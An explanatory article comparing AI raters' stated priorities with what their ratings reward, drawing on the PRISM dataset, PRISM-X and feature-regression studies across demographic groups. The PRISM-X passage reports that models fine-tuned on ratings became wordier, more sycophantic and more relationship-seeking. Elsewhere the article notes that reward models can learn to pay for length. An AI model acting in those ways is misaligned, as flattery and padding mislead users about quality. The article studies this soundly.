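# What raters say they want from AI assistants and what their ratings reward, compared across groups of raters

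## Two records of what a rater wants

Companies that build AI assistants rely on raters, people who score AI responses or choose between them (research papers often call them "annotators"). Researchers can learn what raters want by asking them, before they see any responses, how much they care about qualities such as factuality, creativity or safety. Researchers can also look at which responses raters score highly. These two records often match poorly, and the mismatch could be worse in some groups of people than in others.

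A hypothetical rater in Wellington marks factuality at 95 out of 100 in a questionnaire, above everything else on the list. She then asks two models when Māori chiefs and the British Crown first signed the Treaty of Waitangi. One gives the right year, 1840, in a short sentence. The other writes a friendly paragraph of background but gives the wrong year, 1845. She scores the short answer 60 and the long one 85.

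She may care less about accuracy than she said. She may not have known the date, so the fuller answer seemed more factual to her and she thought she was rewarding accuracy, as she had said she would. Or she may have wanted the background and not minded much about the year. The scores she gives, which are what training uses, are the same in all three cases.

### Where each record goes

Ratings shape assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Raters compare pairs of responses or score single ones. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, then adjust the assistant so that its responses get a high predicted reward.

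A statistical survey of the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), uses a real pair as its running example. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the predicted preference depends on the difference between the two numbers. In the usual form,

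P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so equal rewards mean a coin toss and a lead of 2 means that A wins about 88% of the time. Training pushes r up for responses that resemble the winner. But resemble it in what respect? GPT-4's answer was correct. It was also many times longer, and it came with a caution. A single pair cannot separate these properties. If developers fit a reward model to thousands of pairs in which raters favoured the longer answer, the model will pay for length, whether or not any rater would have asked for it.

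Stated wishes reach assistants through written principles and user settings. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write principles that a model uses to criticise and compare answers, which replaces part of the work that raters do in RLHF. Settings pages and custom instructions also invite users to describe what they want, typically in broad terms like "accurate" or "creative", as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. If a person's stated wishes and ratings disagree, her ratings therefore help to train a different assistant from the one she asks for in her settings.

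In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed more clearly how different the two records are. They fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ratings that people had given in late 2023. They then had 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, talk to the fine-tuned versions and other models without knowing which was which. The raters preferred the fine-tuned versions to the original. The fine-tuned versions were also wordier and more sycophantic (more likely to flatter and agree), and did more to build a relationship with the user. People reward such traits in a short test, and the researchers worry about their effects over a longer time. The 2023 questionnaire had no slider for length, flattery or companionship, but in its free-text box several participants asked for answers that were short, concise or even "blunt".

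### PRISM, the dataset behind most of the evidence

The 2023 ratings, and most of what researchers know about this mismatch, come from PRISM, a public dataset. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected it between 22 November and 22 December 2023 and described it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). To their knowledge, it was the first to link ratings of AI responses to detailed survey answers from the same people. They recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. All 1,500 filled in the survey, and 1,396 then talked to AI models.

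Participants first took a survey, in which they responded to statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses" by moving a slider between "Strongly disagree" and "Strongly agree". The software recorded a number from 0 to 100 but hid it so that participants would not anchor on it. The eight statements covered factuality, good writing, helpfulness, safety, creativity, the inclusion of several viewpoints, fit with the participant's own values, and personalisation. The researchers left personalisation out of the later stages because none of the models was personalised, so seven qualities appear both before and after the conversations. Participants also wrote a few sentences instructing an imaginary AI how to behave, described their own values, and gave their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and country.

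Participants were then asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about a subject on which people in their community or country disagree. The participant typed an opening message, and up to four models, drawn at random from a pool of 21, replied. The participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100, again without showing it to the participant. The top-scoring model then continued the conversation alone, offering two replies at each further turn.

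The opening turn is the most useful for research because different models answer the same words from the same person, so a difference in score cannot come from a harder question or a more generous rater. Raters clearly distinguished between replies; Chen and colleagues found that the best and worst in a conversation typically scored 52 points apart.

After a conversation ended, the participant rated the winning first reply twice on the seven qualities. One set of sliders covered how well the reply had performed ("This response was factual and informative"), and the other covered why the participant had chosen it ("I chose this response because..."). Participants could mark any item as not applicable. They did not rate the losing replies on these qualities, so researchers can assess whether a rejected reply was factual only from its text or from other people's opinions of the model that wrote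 it.

PRISM's participants are spread unevenly across countries. Kirk and colleagues opened 300 places each for the US and the UK, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity taken from simplified census data. They ended up with 386 people in the American sample and 341 in the British one, because some participants came back to finish after the system had given their places to others. Trimming both samples to fit the census more closely leaves 230 Americans and 243 Britons. Of the 1,500 participants overall, only 91 were born in South Africa, 69 in Mexico, nine in India and four in China. Of those grouped under "Middle East", 94% come from Israel. Nearly two-thirds of all participants are White, and well over half have a university degree.

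All participants had to be fluent in English, and about 99% of the text is in English, so PRISM holds almost no evidence on how people rate answers in other languages. Participants were also all crowdworkers completing a task, which can distort scores. Kirk and colleagues cannot rule out that some participants gave a bad model the top mark because it would be more fun to talk to for the rest of the conversation. Most of the conversations are, by design, about values or controversies, where "factual" is often not the relevant quality.

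The models, which include GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, are also old. The researchers told them to answer in about 50 words or fewer, partly to spare the raters effort and partly to keep length from affecting the scores. Most models exceeded the limit, and the average response was 89 words. That is still short for a 2026 assistant, so the PRISM data cannot establish how people weigh accuracy against length in answers that fill the screen.

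### Stated priority, revealed preference and the gap between them

An *attribute* is a quality named in a survey question, such as factuality or safety. A *stated priority* is how important a rater says an attribute of AI responses is in general, rather than in a particular response. Each slider in the PRISM survey records one stated priority.

A *revealed preference* is what a rater's scores or choices imply that they prefer. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues deliberately avoid this term and use "contextual preference" instead, which means only that a person rated this output this way in this conversation. In economics, "revealed preference" carries a set of assumptions that let an observer infer preferences from choices. A shopper who takes tea when coffee is on offer at the same price reveals a preference for tea, provided her choices are consistent, and she gives up the coffee by choosing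 the tea. A rater who scores one answer 85 and another 60 gives up nothing, because they could have scored both 85.

Some evidence supports this caution. RLHF relies on the assumptions that a rater has a preference about each response and that the rating task captures it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both assumptions fail to varying degrees. They cite a 1971 experiment in which people chose one option but gave a higher number to the one they had rejected. Raters can also interpret the same word differently, taking "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive, or practical enough to act on. Later researchers, including Chen and colleagues, have returned to the term "revealed preference". The term is harmless if it means only the preference that the scores imply, but using it doesn't show that ratings are a truer record of what raters want than what they say.

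The *stated–revealed gap* is the mismatch between raters' stated priorities and what their ratings reward. It can't be measured by subtracting one from the other because the two are on different scales. For example, there is no fixed way to convert between a slider setting of 95 and a 12-point rating bonus for an accurate answer.

Researchers therefore compare raters with one another. If the raters who give factuality a higher priority also add more points for it, the two records agree to that extent. If the bonus is the same whatever people said, the sliders carry no information about the scores. *Correspondence* is the degree to which raters who give an attribute higher priority also reward it more in their ratings. Chen and colleagues use the same idea under the name "alignment", a word that already has another job in AI research. In symbols, let S be how far a rater's stated priority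 lies above or below the average. The points that this rater adds for one more unit of the attribute are then

bonus = β + γS.

Here β is the bonus from a rater with an average priority, and γ is the correspondence. The two can vary independently. For example, all raters might reward accuracy strongly (a large β) while the sliders fail to predict who rewards it most (γ near zero). In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the survey sliders and the judgements people made after their conversations, though the apparent strength of the match depends on how researchers measure the attribute.

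### Three questions about groups

Suppose someone claims that the gap is wider among older raters than younger ones, or wider in one country than another. Evidence for such a claim could answer any of three questions:

1. Do the groups differ in what they say? (Compare their average stated priorities.)
2. Do they differ in what they reward? (Compare their average bonuses, β.)
3. Do they differ in how well the two match? (Compare their correspondence, γ.)

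We cannot infer the answer to one of these questions from the answer to another. In a hypothetical example, every member of two groups, North and South, scores an accurate and an inaccurate answer to the same prompt. In each group, half the members give factuality a moderately high priority and half give it a very high one.

| Group | Half of the group | Stated priority for factuality | Extra points for the accurate answer |
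|---|---|---|---|
| North | Lower priority | 75 | 12 |
| North | Higher priority | 95 | 12 |
| South | Lower priority | 75 | 4 |
| South | Higher priority | 95 | 12 |

Raters in both groups give accuracy an average priority of 85, but accuracy earns 12 extra points in North and 8 in South. In North, a rater's slider setting does not predict her scores, even though the group rewards accuracy more. In South, a slider setting 20 points higher goes with 8 more points in the ratings (γ = 0.4). A developer who adapted an assistant to people's stated priorities would therefore be using real information only in South.

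In a second version of the example, every Southern slider is 20 points lower, and North's two halves give bonuses of 8 and 16. The groups now differ in what they say (85 against 65) and still differ in what they reward (12 against 8), but the correspondence is 0.4 in both. Someone who looked only at the averages might well report that the gap varies by group, even though the sliders predict the scores equally well in each.

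Researchers have much more evidence on the first two questions than on the third, partly because the third requires more data. Estimating a group's average stated priority takes one slider reading per person. Measuring how closely stated priorities match ratings takes both records from the same people, enough ratings from each person to show what they reward, and enough people in each group to tell a steep slope from a flat one. PRISM supplies both records for 1,396 people, most of whom held about six conversations. That may be enough to detect a large difference for the US and the UK, but it is not nearly enough for the nine participants born in India.

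## Asking raters what they value

The Wellington rater set a slider to 95 for factuality, and she could set as many other sliders that high as she liked. If a researcher had asked her to rank seven attributes, or to write down how an AI should behave, there would be a different record of her values to compare with her ratings.

### Sliders, rankings and written instructions

Raters use importance sliders to score each attribute separately. A rater can score every attribute as important, or one far above the rest, and the software records the gaps between her scores. She never has to choose between attributes on the sliders, but she often has to when she later rates responses, because the accurate response and the friendly one may come from different models.

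A forced ranking makes a rater choose between attributes in advance. Only one attribute can come first, so raters can't put everything at the top, and a habit of giving high scores can't affect the result. But a ranking records only the order. A rater who finds factuality vastly more important than anything else may submit the same list as a rater who can barely separate the seven attributes, and someone who wants none of them still has to put one first. PRISM asked for slider scores instead, which researchers can convert into a ranking but couldn't recover from one.

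Whether raters are asked to score attributes or rank them probably matters, although the nearest evidence comes from judgements of models, not attributes. In PRISM-X, participants both scored and ranked the same four models just after talking to them. When Kirk and colleagues converted each participant's scores into a ranking, the top model matched the participant's own first choice only 68.8% of the time. Attributes are more abstract, so they are unlikely to be easier to put in order.

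Free text lets raters name things that researchers left off the list, attach conditions, and explain what they mean. PRISM participants wrote instructions to an imaginary AI and could also type extra wishes into an "Other" box beside the sliders. Kirk and colleagues report that 332 people used the box. Some wanted an AI that keeps up with current events, protects their privacy or admits when it doesn't know. One asked for sensitivity to the "indigenous view" and another for "Western cultural norms". Both could have set the "reflects my values" slider to 100, because it records how much a person wants an AI to share their values but not which values.

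Free text doesn't show why a rater leaves something out. If she doesn't mention accuracy, she may not care about it, or she may take it for granted. Free text also doesn't give a numerical measure of how much she wants the things she does mention.

### Crowding at the top of the scale

Chen and colleagues calculated the average importance of each attribute for the participants who went on to talk to AI models. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely the answers spread around the average. The last column shows how many SDs the average is from 100.

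| Attribute | Average importance (0–100) | SD | Room above the average, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 14.3 | 0.7 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 16.2 | 0.7 |
| Fluency (good writing) | 86.8 | 16.2 | 0.8 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 25.1 | 0.8 |
| Diversity (several viewpoints) | 76.0 | 19.8 | 1.2 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 22.2 | 1.4 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 26.3 | 1.7 |

A rater can't score factuality more than 0.7 SDs above the average, however much she cares about it, because the slider ends there. But she can score it almost 89 points below the average. The scores therefore help identify the minority who don't much mind whether an AI is factual, but provide little information about differences among the majority who do. Survey researchers call this a ceiling effect. Scores for "reflects my values" aren't crowded near the top in this way, and Kirk and colleagues found that they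 follow something close to a bell curve.

Suppose a nurse and a comedy writer both set a factuality slider to 92. The nurse would give up any amount of charm for a correct dosage, while the writer would give up very little for accuracy. The slider doesn't measure this difference, and surveying more nurses and comedy writers wouldn't help. Two groups can have the same average and still want very different things when more accuracy means less of something else.

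Crowding also makes correspondence harder to measure, because researchers can estimate γ only from differences in raters' stated priorities. With the same number of raters and equally noisy ratings, the uncertainty in a slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the scores. The slope for factuality (spread 16.2) would therefore be about 1.6 times as uncertain as the slope for "reflects my values" (spread 26.3). A weak match on factuality could be partly due to crowding on the slider.

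Safety has a high average rating, but its standard deviation is nearly as large as that for "reflects my values", so a fair number of people must have rated it low.

### Relative priorities

One way round the crowding is to compare each score with the same rater's other scores. Chen and colleagues take a rater's score for an attribute, subtract her average over all seven, and divide by the SD of her seven scores. Psychologists call this "ipsatizing", and the result is a *relative priority*:

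relative priority = (score − rater's own mean) / rater's own SD.

Ana, a hypothetical rater, sets factuality at 95, and her seven scores have a mean of 90 and an SD of 5. Ben, another hypothetical rater, sets it at 70, and his seven scores have a mean of 55 and an SD of 15.

Ana: (95 − 90) / 5 = +1

Ben: (70 − 55) / 15 = +1

Their ratings of factuality are 25 points apart on the slider but equal after the conversion, because each rated it one of their own standard deviations above their usual answer.

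The conversion discards how much a rater cares overall. Ana thinks nearly everything on the list is essential and Ben is lukewarm about most of it, but both get the same +1. It also discards how far apart a rater placed the attributes. Ana's +1 comes from a gap of five points on the slider, which could be accidental, while Ben's comes from a gap of fifteen. In an extreme case, one rater sets six sliders at 100 and creativity at 90, and another sets six at 100 and creativity at 0. Their relative priorities are identical, even though only the second rater thinks creativity is worthless.

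For comparisons between groups, the loss of the overall level matters most. Each rater's seven relative priorities add up to zero, so no group can come out higher on everything. If women scored every attribute ten points higher than men did, the relative priorities would show no difference. The zero sum also means that a rater can't have a higher relative priority for one attribute without a lower one for at least one other. If all seven vary equally, the average correlation between pairs of attributes must be −1/6, whatever the raters value. So if raters who put factuality high tend to put creativity low, this constraint may explain part of the pattern.

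The formula divides by zero for anyone who gave all seven attributes the same score, so Chen and colleagues had to leave 37 of the 1,500 survey respondents out of their analyses of relative priorities. Some of the 37 may have rushed, but others may think that all seven attributes matter equally. Chen and colleagues also report results for the raw scores, which show whether Ana cares about factuality more than other people do, while relative priorities show whether she cares about it more than she cares about creativity.

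### What people write without a list

The free-text instructions avoid the ceiling because respondents aren't given a list to agree with. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed all 1,500 of them. A typical answer is about 40 words long. One researcher read every answer, made open-ended notes on 400, and then coded the full set against a list of about fifty values. The list came from ValueCompass, a framework based on a psychological theory of basic human values, and the researchers added codes for wanting an AI to seem human and to build a relationship with the user. For each value in an answer, the coder entered 1 if the person wanted it, 0 if the wish was mixed or unclear, and −1 if the person wanted the opposite.

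A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers and agreed with the main coder at a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model coded all the answers and agreed with the main coder about as well (0.51), though the main coder had seen the model's results before her final pass. Both levels of agreement are moderate, so another coder would have produced somewhat different percentages.

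Only a very different coder would change the main result, though. Truthfulness was the most common demand, with 729 people (49%) asking for it. Kindness and support came next at 23%, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22% each, and protection from danger at 21%. Only 9% asked for creativity unprompted, although most people rated it fairly important when the survey brought it up, with an average of about 70 on the creativity slider.

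Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn against reading too much into what people left out. The survey took a median of 13 minutes, so people answered with whatever was on their minds, including what they had recently seen in the news. They may also have left out things that assistants already do well. The question mentioned professional work and storytelling as settings in which an AI might behave differently, which probably prompted some of the answers that distinguish between the two.

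The people who asked for truthfulness did not all ask for the same thing. Most used a bare word such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who said more disagreed about what makes an answer true:

- Some wanted the AI to collect information from all sides and let users make up their own minds.
- Others wanted reliable sources, preferably ones that reflect a consensus of experts.
- A smaller group trusted procedures such as peer review and fact-checking.
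- Some wanted facts that are "unpopular", or asked the AI to reject political correctness where it gets in the way of knowledge.

Raters who all set the factuality slider at 95 could mean different things by truth. Suppose nearly all experts agree on a question and a vocal minority does not. An answer that gives only the expert view would satisfy a rater who asked for consensus but not one who asked for all sides, and a rater who wants unpopular facts may see it as censorship. If their ratings differ as a result, the slider will predict those ratings badly, even if each rater rewards what they meant by truth.

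People disagreed on some subjects. Of the 229 who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 162 who mentioned rules and guardrails, 65% were in favour and 23% against. Many wishes also came with conditions, which a slider cannot record. For example, one person wrote that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked".

### The same people two years later

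PRISM-X gives some idea of how stable raters' stated priorities are, and so whether old survey answers are still a useful guide. Its 530 participants had all written instructions for PRISM nearly two years earlier. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues showed them their old text and asked whether it still represented their preferences, and 92% agreed or strongly agreed.

Over the same period, daily users of AI rose from 5.3% to 32.3% of the group, and people who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% to 2.1%.

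Participants could also edit their old instructions, and 46.8% did. Those who did changed an average of 121 characters, or roughly twenty words. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small on average, but an answer typically has only forty words. Some people only corrected their spelling. Others added exceptions to an absolute rule or tightened the limits on what the AI may do.

To see whether the content had shifted, the researchers used a language model to extract the topics in each answer, then sorted the topics into 20 clusters. Only one cluster changed by more than chance would explain, with the share of people who wanted guidance tailored to them rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

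This method probably overstates stability. People like to be consistent, and they could see their earlier answer and had to type only if they wanted to change it. A blank box would have been a stricter test of stability. The comparison also covers only the written instructions, so it can't show whether someone who set factuality at 95 in 2023 would do so again.

### Differences between groups

Published evidence on whether groups state different priorities is scarce. PRISM's appendices report the distributions of the slider scores, and the correlations between them, only for the sample as a whole. They do break down people's scores for AI responses by age, gender, ethnicity and region, but those scores measure what ratings reward rather than what raters say they value.

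The data are public, so anyone could calculate the slider averages for each group. In the trimmed American and British samples, a difference in averages on the factuality slider would need to be about 3 points to be distinguishable from chance. With two groups of 50 raters, it would need to be more than 6 points.

The free-text answers have the most detailed published breakdown. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale estimated how much more or less often each group asked for a value, holding other characteristics constant. The table gives their main results, with a range where the estimates in their main text and appendix differ.

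| Group | What they asked for | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Kindness and support | −12 |
| Men | Politeness | −6 |
| Men | Creativity | −4 |
| People with a graduate or professional degree | Truthfulness | +11 |
| People with a graduate or professional degree | Careful, critical reasoning | +11 to +12 |
| People with a graduate or professional degree | Politeness | −9 to −11 |
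| Latin Americans | Truthfulness | −13 |
| People from Germanic Europe | Careful, critical reasoning | +21 to +24 |
| People from Nordic countries | Customisation | +19 |

Age made little difference. People aged 55 to 64 were 5 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People aged 35 to 44 asked somewhat more often for careful reasoning, and those over 65 objected less often to an AI that tries to influence its users.

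Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale rightly present these results as a source of hypotheses. They made no predictions in advance and tested 13 values against ten background characteristics, so some differences were bound to look significant by chance. They also used the same data to choose which categories to keep and then to test them, which makes the results look more certain than they are. In the main text, they report two regional differences as significant, a greater demand for customisation in Central and Eastern Europe and a lower demand for multiple viewpoints in sub-Saharan Africa, but both fall just short of the usual threshold in the appendix.

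The statistically strongest results are for men and kindness, graduates and careful reasoning, and the Germanic and Nordic regions. The two regional results are based on very few people. PRISM recruited about 50 participants in the Nordic countries, so a 19-point difference amounts to nine or ten people mentioning customisation. The gender and education results are based on hundreds of people and are more likely to replicate. Graduates might mention more values because they write more, but that would not explain why they mentioned politeness less.

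Even a real difference in what people mention may not reflect a difference in what they value. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale caution that the demographic patterns might disappear if raters were asked about their values directly. Latin Americans wrote about truth less often, but they might give it the same slider rating as everyone else if asked how important it is.

There is little evidence from outside PRISM either. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe direct cross-cultural studies of what people want from AI as scarce, and note that most surveys measure whether people trust AI or feel positive about it. One exception they cite is the Global AI Dialogues, which gathered views from the public in Nigeria, Germany and Japan. All three groups valued accessibility, but when they discussed education, the Nigerian participants took it to mean the quality of the output, while the German and Japanese participants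 took it to mean personalisation.

### Comparing slider scores across cultures

Even if factuality's average score is 93 in one country and 78 in another, people in the two countries might care about it equally.

One possible reason is *response style*, a habit of using a rating scale the same way whatever the question. Some people favor the ends of a scale, others stay near the middle, and some tend to agree with any statement. All of PRISM's importance statements begin "It is important that...", so a habit of agreeing raises every score. Such habits are visible in the scores that PRISM participants gave to AI responses, which cluster at 1, 50 and 100. The software recorded a score of 50 if a participant left the slider where it was.

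How people use rating scales can differ between countries. Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson compared school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (1995). The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans, and the Americans were the most likely to choose the extremes. The differences were modest and did not change the study's comparisons of country averages. Such differences could matter more for PRISM's sliders, where the averages for factuality and helpfulness are close to one end.

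Relative priorities remove a response style if it affects all seven sliders alike. They don't remove the *reference-group effect*, which arises because people judge themselves against those around them. *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) demonstrated this effect. Experts on the cultures concerned agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires did not show the difference. A Japanese respondent asked whether she puts the group first presumably compares herself with other Japanese people, and so may give a middling answer. When the researchers changed the comparison group, the expected differences grew.

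People answered those questionnaires about themselves, whereas PRISM's raters use sliders to answer questions about an AI, so the effect may be weaker in PRISM. But raters still need some standard for what counts as "important". Of two raters who want the same amount of caution, one who lives where strict product rules are normal might set safety at 70 because her wish seems ordinary to her, while one in a more permissive country might set it at 90 because her wish is unusual there. If they share the same standard for factuality, only their safety scores differ, and subtracting each rater's own average leaves most of that false difference.

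## Working out what ratings reward

A score of 80 could mean an excellent reply, an easy question or a generous rater. In a hypothetical example, a generous rater asks for travel advice and scores a 100-word reply 82 and a 120-word reply 80. A strict rater asks for a definition and scores a 30-word reply 42 and a 50-word reply 40. Both raters score their shorter reply higher. But if a researcher pools the four scores, the two longest replies average 40 points more than the two shortest, so raters appear to strongly prefer longer replies.

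Researchers avoid this mistake by comparing only replies that the same rater scored for the same prompt. PRISM's opening turns provide nearly 8,000 sets of such replies.

### A regression within conversations

Chen and colleagues used these sets to estimate how much raters reward each *feature*, which is a property measured from a response's text, such as its word count. Their equation for the score of a response is

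rating = conversation effect + sum of (feature weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error.

The conversation effect is a number that raises or lowers every score in a conversation by the same amount. It accounts for everything the replies have in common, including the rater, the prompt and the rater's mood.

A *feature weight* is how much a rating changes, on average, when a reply has one more unit of a feature and everything else in the equation stays the same. Words and bullet points are measured in different units, so Chen and colleagues put every feature on a common scale, where one unit is the SD of the differences between replies to the same prompt. If a feature has a weight of 2, a reply with one SD more of it scores 2 points higher on average.

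The model effect is a separate number for each of the 21 models. One model might write longer replies than another and also make fewer mistakes. Without the model effect, the estimated effect of length would include some of the points that raters gave for accuracy. The position effect similarly corrects for where a reply appeared on the screen. The error is whatever remains, including the rater's whims and any real quality that none of the features measure.

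The Wellington rater scored a long reply with the wrong date at 85 and a short, correct one at 60. Suppose the long reply is 2 SDs longer and half an SD less relevant to her question, comes from a model that usually scores 3 points higher, and gains nothing from its position. Using the weights that Chen and colleagues found for length (5.56) and relevance (3.69), the long reply should win by

(2 × 5.56) − (0.5 × 3.69) + 3 = 12.3 points.

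The conversation effect is the same for both replies, so it cancels out. She actually rated them 25 points apart, which leaves 12.7 points as error. The equation doesn't include the fact that one of the dates was wrong.

Many combinations of weights would produce a gap of 25 points. The regression finds the combination with the smallest total squared error across all 29,347 responses.

### What PRISM's raters rewarded

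Chen and colleagues measured twelve features. Seven are *text proxies*, chosen to stand in for the attributes on the PRISM sliders. The other five are properties the PRISM survey didn't cover.

| Feature | What the software measures | Attribute it stands in for | Points per SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words, on a logarithmic scale | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Similarity in meaning between reply and prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
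| Lists and headings | Lines with list items, headings or bold text | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of cut-off endings, invented dialogue and repetition | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Similarity to the rater | Similarity in meaning between reply and the rater's self-description | Reflects my values | +0.83 |
| Viewpoint phrases | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | Diversity | +0.65 |
| Positive sentiment | Positive or negative tone of the wording | None | +0.19 |
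| Validation phrases | Phrases such as "great question" | None | +0.09 |
| Caution phrases | Phrases such as "be careful" | Safety | +0.05 |
| Lexical diversity | Variety of vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 |
| Informational density | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Refusal language | Phrases such as "as an AI" | None | −2.14 |

Length has by far the largest weight, and its standard error of 0.31 makes a chance result very unlikely. Length is measured on a logarithmic scale, so going from 30 words to 60 counts the same as going from 60 to 120. Half the replies had 57 words or fewer, so raters may have preferred longer replies because they had room to answer the question, rather than because raters like padding.

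Some of the other labels are broader than what the software measures. "Coherence" here means that the text isn't broken. Nearly 13% of the replies stop mid-sentence because the models hit an output limit, and raters took points off for this. The software counts both right and wrong dates towards informational density, so the small negative weight suggests only that raters gave no extra credit for including more names and numbers. It isn't evidence that they dislike facts. Caution phrases have a weight close to zero (standard error 0.16), so on average raters neither rewarded nor punished standard warnings much.

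The twelve features together explain only a small part of the variation in scores. Which model wrote a reply and where the reply appeared account for 19.5% of the variation within conversations. Adding the seven text proxies raises this to 22.6%, and adding the five other features instead raises it to 23.1%. Adding all twelve raises it to 25.6%, which leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The five features that the survey left out therefore explain at least as much as the seven chosen to match it.

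In later turns, the rater chooses between two replies from the same model. Longer replies still get higher ratings there, but by 1.84 points per SD of length instead of the 5.56 in opening turns, and refusal language lowers ratings by 0.81 points. The weights from the opening turns correctly predict the preferred reply in 54.8% of 17,908 such pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. So length isn't just a sign of a better model, although some of its weight in the opening turns may reflect differences between models that a single number per model can't capture. The weights also depend on the request, and length counts for more when the prompt is long.

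### Finding features without a list

Chen and colleagues could only measure features they had thought of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that derives features from the responses, and applied it to PRISM and six other datasets.

A dataset's *measurable preferences* are the ways its responses differ from one another, and therefore what ratings could show a preference about. Its *expressed preferences* are the differences that predict which response raters chose. If every pair consists of two secular answers or two traditional ones, the ratings can't show which kind people prefer, however many raters take part. Measurable preferences depend only on the responses, so a developer can check them before paying anyone to rate.

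An embedding model first converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning. For each pair of responses, the researchers subtract one list from the other. The differences are hard to interpret directly, so they train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that has 32 features available and reconstructs each difference from only about four of them. This limit favours features that recur across many pairs, such as one response refusing while the other answers. A feature's value is positive if the first response has more of it and negative if the second does.

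The features have no names at this stage, so a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of the difference. A second language model marks which response in each of 300 other pairs better fits that description. The researchers then check whether the marks correlate with the feature, and discard descriptions whose correlation could easily be due to chance. On PRISM, 23 of the 32 features had descriptions that passed this test. The correlations averaged only 0.33 across the seven datasets, so a description is a rough guide to its feature.

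The last step is a regression on raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count),

where σ is the S-shaped function that reward models use to turn a number into a probability. Because the equation includes word count, β shows whether raters favour the feature when the two responses are equally long. For PRISM, Movva and colleagues used only the highest- and lowest-scoring reply in each turn.

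Thirteen of the 23 PRISM features predicted raters' choices. The table shows some of the larger effects as percentage-point changes in how often a response wins.

| What the response does | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an informative answer of several sentences, not a refusal or a brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% |
| Keeps a neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 | 10% |
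| Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 22% |
| Declines to give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Answers only "yes" | −32 | 3% |

Raters apparently wanted a model to discuss a controversial subject without taking a strong side. They also disliked refusals, which Chen and colleagues found by counting phrases.

The descriptions can mislead, though. PRISM raters favoured a feature described as a neutral, formal tone by 9 points, but another feature, described as avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone, has an estimate of −8. From the descriptions alone, raters seem to both like and dislike neutrality. The pairs of replies behind the two estimates presumably differ in some other way, perhaps in how much information the replies contain. Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before relying on a description.

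The features capture much of what is predictable about the choices. Movva and colleagues measured this with the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On PRISM the features scored 0.671, while a reward model they trained on the same data scored 0.722. But before the analysis they removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right, so we can't infer whether raters value accuracy from its absence from the list of features.

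### Same instructions, different responses

Community Alignment, another of the seven datasets, shows how much the replies determine what ratings can reveal. Its raters got the same instruction as PRISM's for starting conversations about values, but they rated different kinds of replies. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote all four replies and was instructed to make their values diverse, so they differ mostly in subject matter, such as whether they mention social justice or the environment. If a researcher found that PRISM's raters cared about tone and Community Alignment's cared about the environment, the replies could explain the difference.

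Even a large expressed preference may not reflect what raters value. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability often had little to do with the question. One person who asked for stylish outfits for a formal event was told to rent or buy second-hand. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to penalise any mention of the environment, even when someone asks about it.

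### Weights for individual raters

Some Community Alignment raters rated enough conversations for Movva and colleagues to estimate how feature weights vary from person to person. They assumed that raters' weights for each feature follow a bell curve, and estimated its average and spread. The spread was small for most features, but for prose rather than lists it was 0.42, about twice that of any other feature. The average weight for prose was −0.37, so most raters preferred lists, but the researchers estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs.

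They then gave individual raters their own weight for this feature, keeping everything else the same for everyone. With 16 conversations per rater, this improved the AUC for predicting the rater's other choices by 1.1%. The gain is small, but a developer could adjust formatting this way without also giving people answers that match their politics.

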